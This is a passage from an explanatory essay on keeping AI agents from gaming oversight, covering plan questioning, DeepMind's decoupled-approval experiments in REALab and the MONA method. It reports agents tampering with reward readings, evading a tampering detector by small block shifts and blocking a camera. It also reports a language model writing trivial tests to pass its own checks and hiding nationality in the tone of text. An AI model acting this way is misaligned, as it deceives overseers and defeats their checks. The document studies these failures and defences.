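A person could also keep the goal in her head and judge the machine's plans before it carries them out. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay proposed this for the burning building. The user asks the genie to describe what it will do. If the plan involves an explosion, he rejects it and asks for another. If the description doesn't mention what happens to his mother, he asks about that. The commenter thinks people are much better at asking questions as they go than at writing a list that covers every case in advance.

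Others objected that a very intelligent genie could use strategies the user wouldn't understand, or change society in ways he wouldn't think to ask about. The commenter replied that he needs to understand only the result. If the genie plans to throw his mother out of the building at 100 miles an hour, he can object without knowing how it would do so. He would still miss some harms. For example, a door the genie opens today might have stopped an assassin's bullet in ten years if it had stayed shut, but ordinary human actions carry the same risk.

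The proposal needs a genie that can plan, talk and answer honestly, which rules out the Outcome Pump, and a user with time to ask questions while the building burns. The commenter accepts that a genie could leave out exactly the wrong thing, but dismisses such a genie as malicious. That dismissal is too quick for a machine that learns from approval, which could leave things out without malice. If descriptions with the wrong thing left out get approval more often, training will favour them.

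The commenter also suggested telling an AI to do what the user means. Another commenter answered that this instruction has no effect unless somebody has already programmed the machine to obey such instructions. Questioning at least doesn't require the machine to share the user's goal, because the user judges each plan himself.

### Decoupled approval

In 2020, DeepMind researchers tested a form of advance approval in REALab, a simulated world they had built so that agents could tamper with their reward. The agent walks around collecting apples, and its reward is the distance between two blocks on the floor, with no separate channel to carry it. The agent can pick up and move both blocks. Moving one corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts every later reading.

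*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from an arrangement much like the commenter's. The agent describes an action, a supervisor scores it by its long-term consequences, and then the agent acts. Because the score arrives before the action, moving the blocks can't change it. But the agent has to wait for a person at every step.

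Their method avoids the wait. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same set of probabilities. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose an apple or the blocks. The supervisor scores the apple 1 and the blocks 0, but moving the blocks adds 10 to the reading. An agent that learns about the action it has just taken sees 1 for the apple and 10 for the blocks, so it learns to move the blocks. If the agent instead draws the action it asks about separately from the action it takes, the extra 10 appears half the time whichever action it asks about. The apple then averages 6 and the blocks average 5, so the apple still scores 1 more.

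The proof assumes that tampering raises every score by the same amount. Suppose instead that tampering persuades the supervisor that moving blocks is an excellent idea, and so adds the 10 only to scores for the blocks. The blocks then average 5 and the apple 1, so the agent learns to tamper. Flattery and persuasion could easily work like this, and Uesato and colleagues say that many realistic kinds of corruption don't satisfy their assumption.

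The main test used a task with small apples worth 1 each and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. An episode counted as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10. In the table, "Q-learning" means learning a value for each action, and "policy gradient" means adjusting the probabilities of actions directly.

| How the agent learns | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
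|---|---|---|
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes even though it had nothing to gain from them, so the best decoupled agent showed no sign of tampering on purpose. The agents with ordinary approval collected apples and exploited the blocks only when they came near them.

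Most of the improvement came with the switch from reward to approval. Part of that may be due to the supervisor, a neural network that had already learned the task from the true reward. Decoupling made a smaller but clear difference, although the figures average only two training runs.

The detector did badly against an agent that had trained against it, a weakness many guards share. That agent learned to shift both blocks a little at a time, and tampered unnoticed in 46% of episodes. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it.

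In the hospital, decoupled approval would need a doctor who could score any proposed treatment by its long-term effects. She would have to know a great deal of medicine, though she wouldn't have to define health.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar idea to plans that take several steps. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step the agent maximises

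immediate reward + approval,

and its training ignores everything that comes later. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in the future. Even a short-sighted machine then has a reason to start a treatment that takes a month to work, because the doctor approves of the first dose today. But it has no reason to befriend a technician this week in order to reach the log next week, because next week's reward never counts towards this week's choice.

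One of the tests takes place in a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees the box go in. Each box pushed into the hole earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. If pushing in one box as intended took 10 steps, the agent would earn 0.90. If blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes took 25 steps, it would earn 1.75.

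An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The MONA agent, which looked one step ahead and had accurate approval, pushed in one box. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well. For each level of error they tried, some planning horizon was long enough for the task but too short for the tampering. The researchers could find that horizon because they knew what the tampering looked like, which the designers of a real system might not know.

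Farquhar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two two-step tasks. In one, it wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but very easy tests, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. Both methods used the same rewards, but the model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward and did better on separate, high-quality tests.

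In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't change its decisions.

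A second model penalised mentions of nationality, but this probably didn't cause the concealment. The researchers once accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the first model still hid it.

The approval mustn't depend on what actually happens. When the researchers based approval on the decisions a separate, frozen model made from each summary, the hidden signals came back because the frozen model responded to the tone. The researchers warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it was good.

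Under MONA, the agent can also cheat within a single step. In the programming task, it could still write the expected answers into its code. It still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the action under review, so a machine that could frighten the doctor into approving today's dose would gain by doing so. The designers have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. Since MONA changes only what training rewards, a model that had picked up other aims might pursue a long plan anyway.

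An agent trained with MONA won't learn good plans that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have marked it down. A hospital that used MONA would miss any cure whose first step its doctors thought was useless.

In January 2025 the researchers thought this drawback was too great for the systems of the time and advised developers to rely on better monitoring first. The Hugging Face incident casts some doubt on that advice, though we can't tell whether MONA would have prevented it.
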